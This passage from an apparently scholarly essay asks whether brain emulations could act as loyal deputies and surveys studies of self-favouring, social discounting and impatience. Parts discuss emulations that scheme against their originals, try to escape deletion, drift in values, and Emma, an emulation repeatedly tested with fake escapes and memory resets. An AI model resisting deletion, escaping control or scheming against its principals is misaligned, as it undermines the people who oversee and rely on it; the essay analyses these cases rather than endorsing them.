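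A commenter objected that any powerful program that dealt with Ana would come to model her accurately, whether or not it was on her side. Wyeth answered that having such a model is different from making decisions by consulting it. The distinction is fair, since a swindler may understand his victim very well. Wyeth sees friendship as support for his view, since closer friends seem to model each other in more detail. That supports the idea that more detail helps, but friends look after each other's interests with only a rough idea of each other's minds, so it doesn't show that a good deputy needs a whole emulation.

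### The argument from one's own emulation

Wyeth believes that near-perfect alignment is possible because he expects it of his own emulation. In outline, his argument is:

1. Engineers could scan a person's brain and run an emulation of it at a higher speed.
2. The emulation would start with the person's memories and values.
3. Some people care about all their future versions, whatever those are made of, and would still care about each other after a scan had split them in two.
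4. The emulation of such a person would want nearly everything that the original wants.
5. So an agent can be more capable than a person and still be almost perfectly aligned with her.

The first premise requires only that emulation be possible in principle. Speed alone would make the emulation more capable in a useful sense. At a thousand times Ana's speed, it could do a year of her thinking in under nine hours.

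The second premise is true, but it doesn't show that Ana and the emulation want the same outcomes, because "I" refers to whichever of them uses it.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise. The copying case showed the gap in it. Ana may care about both her future selves before the scan, but they need not care about each other afterwards. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, distinguishes a person's copy-descendants, who are her later versions, from copy-siblings, who are copies that share an ancestor.

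Wyeth relies on sentiment to fill the gap, expecting that his emulation would be strongly attached to his original and that the original would root for the more capable emulation. He says he certainly feels this way while he doesn't know which of the two he will become, but the emulation will know. Dr. Evil feared for his duplicate only because he might have been the duplicate himself, and the emulation's concern for the original could fade in the same way once it learns which one it is. Wyeth also half-seriously avoids squashing bugs, so that he won't become someone who turns on a weaker version of himself.

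Wyeth supports the fourth premise by listing what he and his emulation would both care about: saving the world from extinction, learning whether a famous mathematical conjecture is true, protecting his family and friends, and being personally involved in all this. He calls the last goal slippery, but thinks the emulation would satisfy it for the original to at least a substantial degree. He then imagines increasing his own sentimentality until the alignment is essentially perfect. This makes it plausible that a perfectly loyal emulation could exist, but not that anyone alive today would produce one.

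The conclusion needs only one example, so many people betraying their originals would not refute it. But the example is one man's prediction of how he would feel in a situation nobody has ever been in.

### Re-centring

Re-centring a value means changing whom its "I" refers to. Copying Ana re-centres her values on the emulation without anybody intending it. Ana and the emulation could agree again if she accepted the change and counted the emulation's actions as her own, or if somebody altered the emulation so that it also ranked outcomes by U(w, Ana, t).

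Wyeth wants to solve mathematical problems himself for the next ten thousand years, and wouldn't be satisfied if somebody else solved them. He says an emulation can serve him only if such values can be re-centred on it, which may not be possible if they are highly indexical. Re-centring fails most obviously when the original refuses the substitute. Usul, who thought of his backup as a kind of life insurance, would refuse it.

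Re-centring could also fail because a value has no separate "I" to change. Wyeth argues that people have to reason about themselves as one part of the world, with thoughts such as "I should reason differently in cases like this". If so, references to the self run all through their concepts and the values they build from them. Ana's wish to swim in the river at Porto involves her arms and the cold on her skin. To re-centre this wish on an emulation, someone would first have to decide what counts as swimming for a computer program.

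If engineers re-centre the emulation on Ana, they must also choose whether it should pursue what she wanted on the day of the scan or what she wants now. These may differ. For example, she may have given up mathematics since the scan.

We can see how much re-centring would change by considering six things Ana might want. Suppose her proof would settle whether P = NP, the open question Wyeth hopes to see answered. The question is, roughly, whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.

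| What Ana wants | Ana and the emulation before re-centring | After engineers re-centre the emulation on Ana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevent a catastrophe | Agree | Agree, with nothing to change |
| Learn whether P = NP | Agree in practice, since whoever finds out can tell the other | Agree that Ana should find out |
| Be the one who proves it | Compete, since only one can be first | Agree, so the emulation helps Ana and doesn't publish a proof of its own |
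| Keep the family safe | Agree | Agree, with nothing to change |
| Live with the family | Compete, unless the family wants both at home | Agree, so the emulation stays away |
| Survive | Agree while both can survive, but compete if only one can | Agree, so the emulation gives way |

If Ana's concern for her family is love for particular people, it needs no re-centring. Even if she thinks of them as "my family", the emulation will at first use the phrase for the same people, because it remembers the same childhood and wedding. But if "my family" means the people one is legally related to, the emulation may have no family.

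The wish to learn the answer is indexical, since each of them wants to know it herself, but it causes no conflict because they can share the answer. Indexical values lead to competition only when there isn't enough of something for everyone who wants it. Only one of them can be the first to find the proof, and in most households only one can fill Ana's place.

An emulation acting as Ana's deputy, however loyal, can't fulfil her wish to be the one who finds the proof. If the emulation finds a proof in an afternoon, it can only give her hints, and with enough hints she will no longer be the one who found it. Nobody can live with her family on her behalf, either. An emulation helps with wishes like these only if Ana counts what it does as at least partly her own doing.

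How much she must value the emulation's proof before she should hand over the work depends on how much better the emulation is at the task. Suppose she has a 30% chance of finding the proof if she works on it, the emulation has a 90% chance, and only one of them can do the work. If she values the emulation's proof at a fraction f of her own, handing over the work is worth 0.9f to her and keeping it is worth 0.3, so she should hand it over if f is above one third. Wyeth, who thinks his emulation's success would satisfy him to a substantial degree, would presumably hand it over. Someone whose f is zero should keep the work, however small her chance of finding the proof.

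### People who want no substitute, and people who need none

Dai raised the problem with Wyeth in the comments on *Alignment as uploading with more steps*. Some people want to be powerful or clever themselves and would get nothing from a powerful emulation. Others don't need an emulation, because they don't mind who is powerful and would be happy for an AI unrelated to them to take over the world if everyone did well as a result.

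Wyeth didn't take up this question in his reply, but his post had already conceded much of the point. He suspected that an emulation is good enough for some people and not for others. He also accepted that a completely selfless altruist may be a counterexample to necessity, since an emulation of one of her altruistic friends might serve her just as well. But he wondered whether any two altruists have exactly the same values, or whether they overlook small differences while there is so much suffering to prevent. His proposal therefore best suits people who care about what they themselves do and become but would accept an emulation's achievements as their own.

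Dai also pressed Wyeth on survival. When Wyeth said he was "trying not to die", Dai replied that this aim is very ill defined. If most beings with Wyeth's experiences live in computer simulations, his best way to survive might be to find out what the simulators want. Wyeth answered that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone on Earth, himself included, and that speculation about immortality doesn't make him drive recklessly. His answer is sensible, but it replaces an indexical aim with a mostly non-indexical one. "Nobody on Earth dies" is much easier to delegate than "I don't die", because the deputy doesn't have to know who "I" refers to.

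An emulation that served Ana perfectly might still be bad for Ben. *3. Uploading*, part of a series on AI and ethics, argues that emulations would not be aligned with other people, or with one another, because people aren't aligned with one another. A commenter gave Wyeth the example of a charming chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on anybody else. Wyeth replied that there should be many emulations, so that the decent ones could band together against the others, as people do now. That plan works only if no single emulation gets too far ahead of the rest.

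### Drift

Even a perfect emulation starts to diverge from its original as soon as it starts running. A commenter told Wyeth that his own values had changed over ten years, and that a copy running much faster would change much sooner. In *The Age of Em*, a book about an economy run by emulations, or "ems", Hanson (2016) uses "kilo-em" for one that runs at a thousand times human speed. A kilo-em would live through ten years in less than four days.

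Wyeth replied that people usually approve of how their values have changed. He feels protective towards the person he was 10 or 15 years ago and can't imagine letting anyone kill him. The commenter suspected that this approval is mostly a tautology, since people value what they now value, and said he could imagine centuries of drift producing a version of himself that would horrify him. He added that a child of four or five would want Wyeth to spend his money on sweets and toys. Wyeth answered that he still wants to play with swords, as he did at that age.

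Wyeth describes the approval of a later self looking back, but if an emulation is to be Ana's deputy, it matters to her whether she approves of its later values, and she has not lived through whatever changed them. Wyeth's affection for his younger self does support weak sufficiency, since an emulation might feel the same about its original for a long time. But people can be fond of their younger selves and still ignore what those selves wanted.

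Wyeth acknowledges most of this in the post. He expects that an emulation made from a single scan would drift unless someone took steps to prevent it, and that it would have to keep studying its original just to understand her goals. He suspects that under most conditions strong sufficiency would eventually decay to weak sufficiency or worse. One commenter suggested building a program that models the whole world, including Ana, and extracting an up-to-date model of her whenever anyone needs one. Wyeth thought this might work but would be harder than learning to imitate her.

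Shulman describes a cruder remedy: restarting the emulation from the original scan every day. The emulation would never drift from Ana as she was when scanned, although the living Ana would keep changing. It would also have to agree to lose that day's memories every evening, which it might regard as dying.

### Whether copies would sacrifice themselves for each other

Shulman thinks that many emulations would agree. He considered groups of copies made from one person, which he called superorganisms if each member would give up its life for the group's aims. Such a group would be extremely productive because it could record a member when she was rested and alert, make a fresh copy from the recording for each short task, and delete the copy when the task was done, whereas self-concerned copies would try to escape.

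Shulman suggests that copies might accept deletion for different reasons. Some share Parfit's view that psychological connection is what matters, and might think that replacing a copy with one recorded the night before is no worse than forgetting an evening's drinking. Others may believe that deletion is death but value something else more. He compares them to a soldier who would die for her country, and would do it a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects.

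Even a person with neither attitude would have a motive to give her copies one. Before the scan, as in the copying case, she would want them to be less selfish towards each other than she is towards other people.

Shulman expects competition to favor superorganisms. Once emulations are cheap, people will make more of them until wages barely cover the cost of running one, and a group with even a small advantage could then outbid its rivals for computers. He gives the example of a war in which attacking first destroys the enemy, but retaliation kills 90% of the attacker's population. That would be a catastrophe for self-concerned individuals, but a superorganism could replace its dead from recordings and would regard the loss as routine.

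Hanson agrees that short-lived copies would be common but doubts that they would need to share values. In *The Age of Em*, emulations start the working day by making copies that last until the job is done. They regard a copy's end as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember rather than a death, because the emulation that made it lives on. All the copies of one human form a clan, whose members trust one another more than families or identical twins do today.

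In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson argues that contracts, property rights and trade could achieve most of what Shulman wants from self-sacrifice. An emulation could agree to the terms of its copy's life before making the copy, including that the copy will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. Shared values have greater drawbacks. Evolution has already made people about as loyal to small teams as it could, so Hanson expects that extra loyalty would reduce something else, such as mental agility. Copies that do different jobs would also adapt to them, and keeping their values identical would take a lot of effort.

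Shulman's proposal would change the values of Ana's deputy so that it no longer minds being deleted. Under Hanson's, the deputy may still mind very much, but somebody enforces an agreement that it remembers making. It made that agreement when it was Ana, or at least when it expected to be both the copy and the survivor, but by the end of the day it knows that it is the copy. As in the copying case, a policy that seemed good beforehand can look bad to whoever has to carry it out, so Hanson's contracts would need enforcement because the copies' values are indexical.

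In *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, Oesterheld draws on Hanson's book to predict what emulations would come to value. Selection would strongly disfavor those unwilling to make short-lived copies. Emulations might still want at least one of their copies to survive, but mind much less about the death of any single one. They could come to believe that clans are what matter morally, much as many people care more about preserving a species than about its individual animals.

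A wish that "my clan" should survive is still indexical, even if selection has expanded the self it refers to from one copy to a whole clan. Moving the mark for "me" from one copy of Ana to another would leave the ranking of outcomes unchanged, but moving it to a copy of Ben would change the ranking, because "my clan" would then refer to Ben's.

Selfish copies might also cooperate because they know that they think alike. Oesterheld imagines making 19 copies of an emulation and having all 20 play a game in which each can give to the others. Suppose that a player who gives loses 1 unit, and the other players share 2 units equally. Each player is 1 unit better off not giving, whatever the others do. But if recent copies nearly always make the same choice, each can expect to gain 1 unit if she gives and nothing if she doesn't. Anyone who treats her own choice as evidence of what the others will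 do should therefore give, even if she cares vastly more about herself than about her copies.

This kind of cooperation would not make a deputy reliable. The 20 copies face the same choice at the same time, whereas the emulation with access to Ana's savings faces a decision that she doesn't. She and the emulation would also think less alike as their experiences diverged. Oesterheld says that his predictions about values should change anyone's probabilities by single percentage points at most. Those predictions are also about emulations that survive years of competition, which the emulation of a mathematician who simply wants some help would not have gone through.

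### Resentment and the wrong of making an emulation serve

Wyeth admits that an emulation might turn against an original who forced it to work constantly for no reward. It could try to break out and steal the original's life, which it would think of as its own. He says he would never exploit his emulation, and he expects it wouldn't scheme against him. He accepts that torture could probably turn almost any emulation against its original, but thinks such cases could be very rare. He also believes some people are sentimental enough that their emulations would willingly be their slaves.

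Oesterheld points out that when an emulation creates copies of itself to fill particular jobs, each copy may be less inclined to resent its existence because it remembers deciding that such a life was worth living. He adds that resentment is still possible and mentions Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, which opens with a newly made copy who resents existing.

Whether the emulation resents its position is a separate question from whether anyone has wronged it. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Her builders repeatedly trick her into thinking she has escaped, to see what she will do. When she makes a choice they dislike, they erase her memory, adjust her mind and test her again. They induce fear whenever she has certain thoughts, until she stops having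 them. For office work, they reset her to a state in which she believes she has just had a nap after a pleasant holiday. By the time they release her to the public, she and her copies have spent billions of subjective years in testing.

Bradley and Saad argue that if Emma is conscious and has the mental abilities of an adult human, this treatment is gravely wrong, as it would be if someone did it to a human. They think there is a strong presumption against trying to align such a being until someone has shown how to do it ethically, though they don't claim that this is impossible.

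Emma is a blend of many people, so she has no original whose wishes she could serve. But part of the argument applies to Ana's emulation too. To make it a perfectly loyal deputy, engineers would have to replace its concern for its own survival, work and place in the family with concern for Ana's. Ana could agree to this before the scan, and the emulation would remember agreeing. It might even be content afterwards, but that would prove little, because Emma's builders also adjust her until her new values feel authentic.

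A re-centred emulation would also be a less accurate copy. Ana wants to survive, so an emulation that cares only about whether Ana survives, and not about its own survival, differs from her in one of her strongest wishes. An unaltered emulation will sometimes compete with Ana, which re-centring prevents, but it has the best claim to think as she does.

Advisers avoid part of this problem, because an emulation can report Ana's wishes without giving up its own. Wyeth suggests running an emulation for only twenty seconds, so that it could warn its original that she was about to take a reasoning step she would soon regret. Such an emulation would have almost no time to drift and little opportunity to compete with her. But someone would still be switching off a mind that wants to live, unless Hanson is right that it would regard this as forgetting.

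### Emulations and personal models in 2026

Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. In 2010, Shulman cited a technical roadmap whose estimates suggested it might be feasible by mid-century. In 2025, Bradley and Saad described progress towards detailed emulations as modest and said such emulations may be decades away, if they ever arrive. They also mentioned impressive but little-known recent advances, and expected better scanning and simulation to bring more. Progress could speed up if AI systems took over some of the research. Rougher models of the brain may arrive well before detailed ones.

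Wyeth hopes to build an emulation without a complete brain scan. He would train a program to predict a person's actions from recordings of her brain activity. As training went on, he would increase the delay between the recordings and the actions, so that the program had to learn how she decides instead of reading off decisions she had already made. He would start from an untrained program because adapting a large existing model might produce something much cleverer than the person that doesn't think as she does.

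Some people are already trying to make existing language models answer as a particular person would. A commenter on *Alignment as uploading with more steps* described a project called sideloading, in which volunteers give a language model a very long prompt about someone's life. He found the results surprisingly good for such limited technology, and had published his own file so that anyone could experiment with it. Another commenter was convinced that current models could already imitate a person to some degree if they had enough of her conversations, diaries and photographs. Both accounts are impressions rather than measurements, and Wyeth warned that a model adapted in this way is unlikely to behave as the person would in situations unlike those it has information about, especially if it relies on a prompt alone.

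A model could give all of Ana's answers correctly without having her values. Wyeth discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison of such a model to an alien actress, who has to be cleverer than the person she plays to predict what that person will do. An actress playing Ana can say "I want to finish my proof" at the right moment without wanting it finished. That need not matter in an adviser, as long as what it says about Ana is true. A deputy would also have to act on her wishes when nobody was checking its answers, and a successor would have to want to finish the proof.

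## How much people differ in favouring self, near and now

No study has measured how indexical anyone's values are. To do so, researchers would have to change who a person is, or what time it is for her, and keep everything else the same. Instead they ask people how much money they would give up for somebody else, how they would divide money between a friend and a stranger, or whether they would wait for a larger payment. Their answers differ widely, but a wish that doesn't refer to "I" or "now" could lead to any of these choices.

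| What researchers compare | What people choose between | What else could explain the choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self and others | Money for oneself or for another person | The other person's need, or customs about gifts |
| Own group and strangers | Money for a friend or for a stranger | Love for that particular friend |
| Now and later | A small payment soon or a larger one later | Urgent bills, or doubt that the later payment will come |

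### Giving up money for other people

People will usually give up less for someone they feel less close to, which psychologists call social discounting. Jones and Rachlin (2006), in *Social Discounting*, asked how much money people would forgo so that somebody else could have $75. In the usual version of the task, a participant imagines a list of the 100 people closest to her, in order of closeness. She then chooses between, for example, $85 for herself and $75 for number 20 on the list. The choice is repeated with the amount for herself falling in $10 steps to $5, while the other person's stays at $75. If she keeps the $75 but gives up the $65, the researchers take $70 as the most she would sacrifice for that person.

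Jones and Rachlin found that the amount falls along a curve called a hyperbola:

v = V / (1 + kN)

N is the other person's place on the list, V is the undiscounted value of the reward, v is the amount the participant would give up, and k measures how quickly her generosity falls with distance. If k is 0.05 and N is 50, the denominator is 3.5, so she would give up $75/3.5, or about $21. She would give up about $71 for the first person on the list and $12.50 for the hundredth.

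If a dollar is worth the same to everyone, her self-weight towards person N is 1 + kN. In the example, she values $3.50 for number 50, or $6 for number 100, as much as $1 for herself. This formula gives her a different self-weight for each person on the list, whereas the one in the first section gave her a single self-weight for all other people.

Most of these choices are hypothetical. Booysen, Moloi and colleagues (2017), in *Incentivising the Social Discounting Task*, randomly assigned 117 students to a paid or unpaid version of the task and found only weak evidence that payment changed the results. What people give up seems to matter more than whether they are paid. According to *Social discounting of pain*, people will endure pain to spare an anonymous stranger, and will pay more to relieve another participant's pain than a similar pain of their own. In the paper's own experiment, 67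 adults making hypothetical choices showed more concern for the pain of people close to them than for their own, but this extra concern fell steeply with social distance. Someone can therefore have a self-weight above 1 for money and below 1 for pain.

### Where closeness made no difference

Researchers have often described social discounting as a general human tendency. Tiokhin, Hackman and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizability is not optional*, found that 40 of the 43 groups of participants in comparable studies consisted of Americans, university students or both. So they ran a social discounting task with 40 American students, 200 people in villages in Bangladesh and 44 people in a rural settlement in Indonesia.

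Many of the villagers could read only a little, so each participant named the 20 people she felt closest to outside her household and ranked them, in Indonesia by sorting cards. She then chose between paper tickets behind a screen, and a lottery decided which of her choices counted. The stakes were worth between half a day's and a full day's wage. The researchers paid the Bangladeshi participants in rice because they feared that money might harm friendships.

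Among the American students, a generosity score fell from about 0.71 for the closest person to 0.41 for the twentieth closest, when neither was related to the student and both were needier. In Bangladesh and Indonesia, closeness had no detectable effect of its own. The recipient's need affected generosity in all three countries, and most participants in each mentioned it when they explained their choices. A majority mentioned relationships in the United States, but not in Bangladesh or Indonesia.

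The Bangladeshi villagers still favoured themselves, though. Of the 200, 160 gave nothing to anyone, even when giving up half a kilogram of rice would have provided someone else with 5 kg. Taken at face value, this implies a self-weight above 10 towards every person on the list. The Indonesians were about as generous as the Americans. So people in two places can both ignore closeness but differ greatly in how much they favour themselves.

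A refusal may reflect manners more than how much someone cares. In interviews, Bangladeshis said that people frown on giving to someone who isn't in need, because it looks like a claim to superiority. Indonesians said that a person who has a windfall ought to share it. The study also left out everyone who lived with the participant, so it doesn't show that villagers care as much about an acquaintance as about their own children.

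The American pattern also appears outside rich countries. *Cultural Differences in Investing in Others and in the Future* reports that social distance affected choices in Turkana (Kenya), Hunan (China) and St. Louis (United States). In *Cross-cultural study of kinship premium and social discounting of generosity*, Chinese students gave more to close family than French students did, but the two groups were equally generous to everyone else. Family customs may therefore explain some apparent differences in selfishness.

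### Kidney donors

A few people give a kidney to a stranger. *Social discounting and distance perceptions in costly altruism* (Vekaria, Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues, 2017) compared such donors with other adults. The researchers' university reported that the donors would sacrifice as much for the hundredth person on their list as the average person would for the twentieth (Georgetown University, 2017). In the formula, this makes a donor's k a fifth of the average. If the average k were 0.05, a typical person's self-weight towards number 100 would be 6 and a donor's would be 2.

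The donors felt as distant from strangers as other people did, but they gave strangers' welfare more weight. This suggests that they have different values, rather than a mistaken sense of who is close to them.

Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues extended the comparison to other kinds of altruist in *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations of real-world extraordinary altruists* (2023). They gave the discounting task to 217 altruists and 58 ordinary adults. Humanitarian aid workers, liver donors and kidney donors (both those who gave to a stranger and those who chose the recipient) discounted less than the ordinary adults. Bone marrow donors and people who had risked their lives in a rescue did not clearly differ from the ordinary adults.

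All these people had already done something remarkable when the researchers tested them, so the experience may have changed their values, or they may want to live up to it. Kalenscher (2017), in a commentary on the first study, considered the desire for social approval as an explanation but pointed out that people sometimes frown on giving an organ to a stranger. Rhoads, O'Connell and colleagues (2023) later found, in *Neural responses underlying extraordinary altruists' generosity for socially distant others*, that a short course in loving-kindness meditation, which aims to increase goodwill towards others, did not make people more generous in the task, so such training doesn't seem to produce whatever makes donors different.

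*Is costly punishment altruistic?* reports that kidney donors and ordinary adults scored similarly on two other measures, self-rated empathy and social value orientation. The second is a standard measure of how people divide benefits between themselves and others. The version used in the study had no option that helped another person but left the chooser worse off, as donating a kidney does, so it may have missed the relevant difference.

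Donors also don't seem to care less about their own people, even though their k for strangers is small. *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* found that donors valued loyalty to their group as much as others did. In *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality*, the people closest to donors did not describe worse relationships with them.

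### Effective altruists

Effective altruists try to do the most good they can with their money and time, often for people they will never meet, so they probably belong near the low end of the range. In *What Psychological Traits Predict Interest in Effective Altruism?* (2022), Lucius Caviola and colleagues developed questionnaires for two attitudes. The first is willingness to make sacrifices for others, including those far away, and the second is willingness to put the most effective way of helping ahead of one's own attachments. Effective altruists scored much higher than the public on both. Among the public, the two attitudes were only weakly related, so a very generous person may still not want to help distant strangers before her neighbours.

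These questions measure agreement with statements, so they don't yield a self-weight. Donations are more revealing. Suppose Ana earns $50,000 a year and can send money to people who live on $500. Assume also that the good an extra dollar does a person is inversely proportional to their income. If she gives away 10%, as many effective altruists pledge to do, the next dollar would still do 90 times as much good for the recipient as for her. By keeping it, she acts as if her self-weight were 90. This exaggerates her selfishness if she needs the money to support a family or to keep a job that pays for her donations. But even people who believe that everyone counts equally rarely live as though their self-weight were 1.

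### Dividing money between friends and strangers

In *Moral Universalism* (2019), the economists Enke, Rodríguez-Padilla and Zimmermann studied how people treat "us" and "them" separately from how they treat themselves. Americans divided a hypothetical $100 between a random person and a member of one of their own groups, such as a neighbour, a colleague or someone who shared their religion. They could keep none of it, so unlike kidney donors and effective altruists, they sacrificed nothing of their own. Someone who divides the money equally is a universalist, though she may still be very selfish with her own money.

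The 6,591 participants each divided money 16 times and 100 "trust points" 16 times, the latter to show whom they trusted more. On average, they gave about 62 of every 100 dollars or points to the member of their own group. How universalist a person was overall explained about 32% of the variation in answers, and which group was in question explained about 8%. So someone who favours her neighbours will usually favour people of her own religion too. Older and more religious people were the least universalist, and men, rich people and rural people were also less universalist than others.

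Universalists gave less to local causes and more to global ones, which suggests that the questions measure something that affects behaviour. They also had fewer friends and felt lonelier. The kidney donors' partners described something different, perhaps because universalism, as Enke and colleagues define it, means caring more about outsiders and correspondingly less about insiders. A universalist is no more altruistic in total than anyone else, whereas a kidney donor seems to care more about strangers without caring less about her friends.

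In *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) asked nearly 64,000 people in 60 countries shorter versions of these questions. Most respondents divided a hypothetical $1,000 three times. Two of the divisions were between a stranger in their own country and someone connected with them, and the third was between a compatriot and a person from anywhere in the world. The interviewers told them that the two recipients had the same standard of living.

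About a quarter of people split the money equally, and 6% always gave everything to the closer person. On average, the closer person got about 63%. In economists' simplest model, people divide the money in proportion to the weight they give each recipient, so the closer person counts for about 1.7 times as much as the other. The closer person's average share ranged from 54% in Ethiopia to about 74% in China, India and Israel. By the same calculation, the closer person counts for about 1.2 times as much in Ethiopia and 2.8 times as much in China.

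Differences between these national averages accounted for only 8.4% of the variation between people, though some of the rest comes from errors in the answers. In 55 of the 60 countries, people favoured their family more than any other group. Women and younger people were somewhat more universalist almost everywhere. Graduates were more universalist than others in rich Western countries but less so in poorer ones.

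Respondents asked what would be morally right gave almost the same answers as those asked what they would do. Many people who favour their family evidently think they ought to. This makes it harder to treat their answers as a measure of what they want, because someone can feel bound to help her brother but be fonder of her neighbour.

The questions also can't separate concern for Norway from concern for "my country", because a Norwegian with either concern would give more to a compatriot than to a foreigner. Equal splits are easier to interpret, since someone who gives both the same amount doesn't appear to have much of either concern.

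### Political ideology and the heat maps

*Moral Universalism and the Structure of Ideology* (Enke, Rodríguez-Padilla and Zimmermann, 2022) surveyed about 11,000 people in five Western countries and found that universalists wanted more government spending on foreign aid, welfare and the environment, and less on the military and border control. People on the right supported redistribution within a local community as much as people on the left did, so the two sides may disagree less about how generous to be than about who should benefit. In the 60-country survey, however, universalism predicted very little about political views in low- and middle-income countries.

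An earlier paper, *Ideological Differences in the Expanse of the Moral Circle* (2019), by Adam Waytz and colleagues, reported seven studies. American liberals expressed more concern than conservatives for friends relative to family, and for the world relative to the nation. In one study, participants saw nested circles, from their immediate family at the centre to everything in existence at the edge, and clicked on one. The paper became famous for its two heat maps of these clicks, in which the conservatives' bright area was near the centre and the liberals' was near the edge.

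Many people who shared the picture took it to show that liberals care more about strangers, or even trees and rocks, than about their own families. Others objected that a click marked how far a participant's moral concern extended, so someone who clicked near the edge was including everyone further in. That reading fits the task better, and it means the heat maps show whom people care about at all, not whom they care about most. The paper's other studies do support a difference in relative concern, but a much smaller one than many people inferred from the picture.

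### Waiting for money

In the best-known comparison of patience across countries, *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (2018), Armin Falk and colleagues asked about 80,000 people in 76 countries to choose between a payment today and a larger one in twelve months. They also asked how willing people were in general to give something up now to benefit later. People in northern and western Europe and in the English-speaking countries were the most patient on average, but, as with universalism, patience varied more within countries than between them.

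People can be impatient about money for reasons other than near bias. A farmer who takes the money today may have a debt to pay, or may doubt that the researchers will come back. But wealth doesn't fully explain differences in impatience. *Cultural Differences in Investing in Others and in the Future* describes a survey of students in 45 countries in which discount rates had little or no connection with income, inflation or interest rates, and were more closely related to how people in each culture thought about time.

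Even genuine impatience passes the marker test only if people's preferences reverse as a payment gets close, as in Kosoy's example of hyperbolic discounting. Such reversals seem to be common. *Cultural Similarities and Differences in Social Discounting* reports that people tend to prefer $450 now to $500 in a week, but prefer $500 in five years and a week to $450 in five years.

In *The Globalizability of Temporal Discounting* (2022), Kai Ruggeri and colleagues tested 13,629 people in 61 countries for present bias, which is extra impatience when one of the payments is immediate, and for four other departures from exponential discounting. They found all five at fairly consistent rates around the world. People with lower incomes did not show significantly different patterns, but a country's inequality and wider financial circumstances were related to how its people chose. Present bias is the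 closest this literature comes to direct evidence of an indexical value, since it depends on which day is today. Distrust could still explain some of it, because only an immediate payment carries no risk of going undelivered.

With pain, people often prefer the opposite. In *Social discounting of pain*, participants strongly preferred to have a pain immediately than to have it later, presumably to avoid dreading it. Parfit's Proximus, who would accept far more pain to put it off, would have been very unusual among them. Earlier is better for both money and pain, so neither "people care less about the distant future" nor "people want to put off anything bad" describes them well. (The experiments on future bias, described above, compare past with future pains and so measure something else again.)

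### Twins as near-copies

Identical twins are the closest real case to a copied person, because they share nearly all their genes. Hamilton's rule implies that they will favour each other more than fraternal twins, who are only as closely related as other siblings.

In *Cooperation and Competition Between Twins* (1999), Nancy Segal and Scott Hershberger had nearly a hundred pairs of twins play the prisoner's dilemma many times. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. Identical twins cooperated more often than fraternal twins.

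This fits Hamilton's rule, but there are other explanations. Identical twins often spend more time together and feel closer, so they may cooperate as good friends would. A twin may also think "she will do whatever I do", which gives her a selfish reason to cooperate, as in Oesterheld's game with 20 copies.

We can learn even less about copies from twins. Ana's emulation would remember her childhood as its own, want to finish her proof and expect to go home to her family. No twin remembers having been the other, and by adulthood each usually has her own work, home and marriage. A copy might therefore feel closer to its original than any twin does to the other, but it would also have much more to compete with her about. Twins are also two people from the start, so neither has ever expected to become both, as Ana might on the night before her scan. Their behaviour therefore can't show whether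 the concern that comes with that expectation would survive the copying.

### What explains the differences

The Bangladeshi villagers' views about gifts suggest that customs explain part of the variation between places. Cappelen and colleagues tested several older ideas about where such customs come from. Universalism was lower in countries whose people historically depended on large extended families, perhaps because people there mainly worked and traded with relatives. It was also lower where farming had relied on irrigation, which neighbours had to maintain together. These are correlations between countries, and something else the countries have in common could explain any of them.

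The researchers also found that people who had spent more of their lives under democracy were more universalist than people of the same age elsewhere, after allowing for differences between countries. This result depends on a correction to the survey data. About 11% of answers gave more to the more distant person, and many of these looked like misunderstandings, so the researchers reversed the answers of about 7% of respondents. Without this correction, most of their findings were the same, but the effect of living under democracy was no longer statistically significant.

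People in the same country differ so much that customs can't be the whole explanation. Dufner discussed the weakening of psychological connections over time as a possible justification for near bias, but this weakening may also help to cause the bias. *Psychological connectedness and intertemporal choice*, which takes the idea from Parfit, reports that people who felt more connected to their future selves discounted future benefits less.

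According to *Delaying rewards has greater effect on altruism when the beneficiary is socially distant*, the psychologist Howard Rachlin and his colleague Bryan Jones similarly suggested that both kinds of discounting depend on how far a person's sense of self extends, to her later life in one case and to other people in the other. If so, more patient people should also tend to be more generous.

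There is some evidence that favouring oneself and favouring the present are linked. When researchers delay a reward for the participant and a reward for someone else by the same amount, participants become more willing to let the other person have the reward. People seem to favour themselves most strongly when they can have the benefit now. But this effect comes from changing the delay, so it doesn't show that patient people are more generous. Falk and colleagues found only a weak association between patience and altruism, and *Social discounting of pain* found only a weak one between impatience and favouring oneself.

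Favouring oneself and favouring one's own group also don't always go together. Most of the Bangladeshi villagers kept everything and made no distinction between closer and more distant acquaintances. Kidney donors gave up more than most people for strangers, but were as loyal to their own group as anyone else. In the American survey, universalists did give more of their own hypothetical money to a stranger, with a correlation of 0.29, where 1 would be a perfect match, but part of that correlation is automatic because both questions ask about gifts to a random person. So there is little sign of a single trait that makes some people's values more indexical than others'. If Ana is unusually fair to strangers, we can't safely infer that she is also patient, or that she has no special concern for her family.

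### An experiment that would separate the two kinds of value

To find out whether people's values are indexical or attached to particulars, researchers need to change what "I" or "here" refers to while the particular people and things stay the same. For "here", they could recruit people who are about to move to another town. Just before the move and again within a week after it, each person would divide money between a random resident of the old town and a random resident of the new one. Someone who cares about whoever is near her would switch to favouring the new town, while someone attached to the old town would still favour it. The second test has to come early, before she becomes attached to the new town. A comparison group who stayed at home would show how much answers change without a move.

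Changing who "I" refers to requires a thought experiment. Each participant would imagine that engineers have made an emulation of them, and that only the original or the emulation can receive some benefit. The researchers would randomly assign half the participants to answer as the original and half as the emulation.

| What the participant wants | Who gets the benefit if she answers as the original | Who gets it if she answers as the emulation |
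| --- | --- | --- |
| "I do well" | The original | The emulation |
| "The original does well" | The original | The original |
| "Everyone with these memories does well" | No preference | No preference |

The researchers could also measure how strong each preference is by making the benefit larger for one of the two. If people who answered as the emulation gave up a benefit of 1 only when the original would get more than 3, their self-weight towards the original would be about 3.

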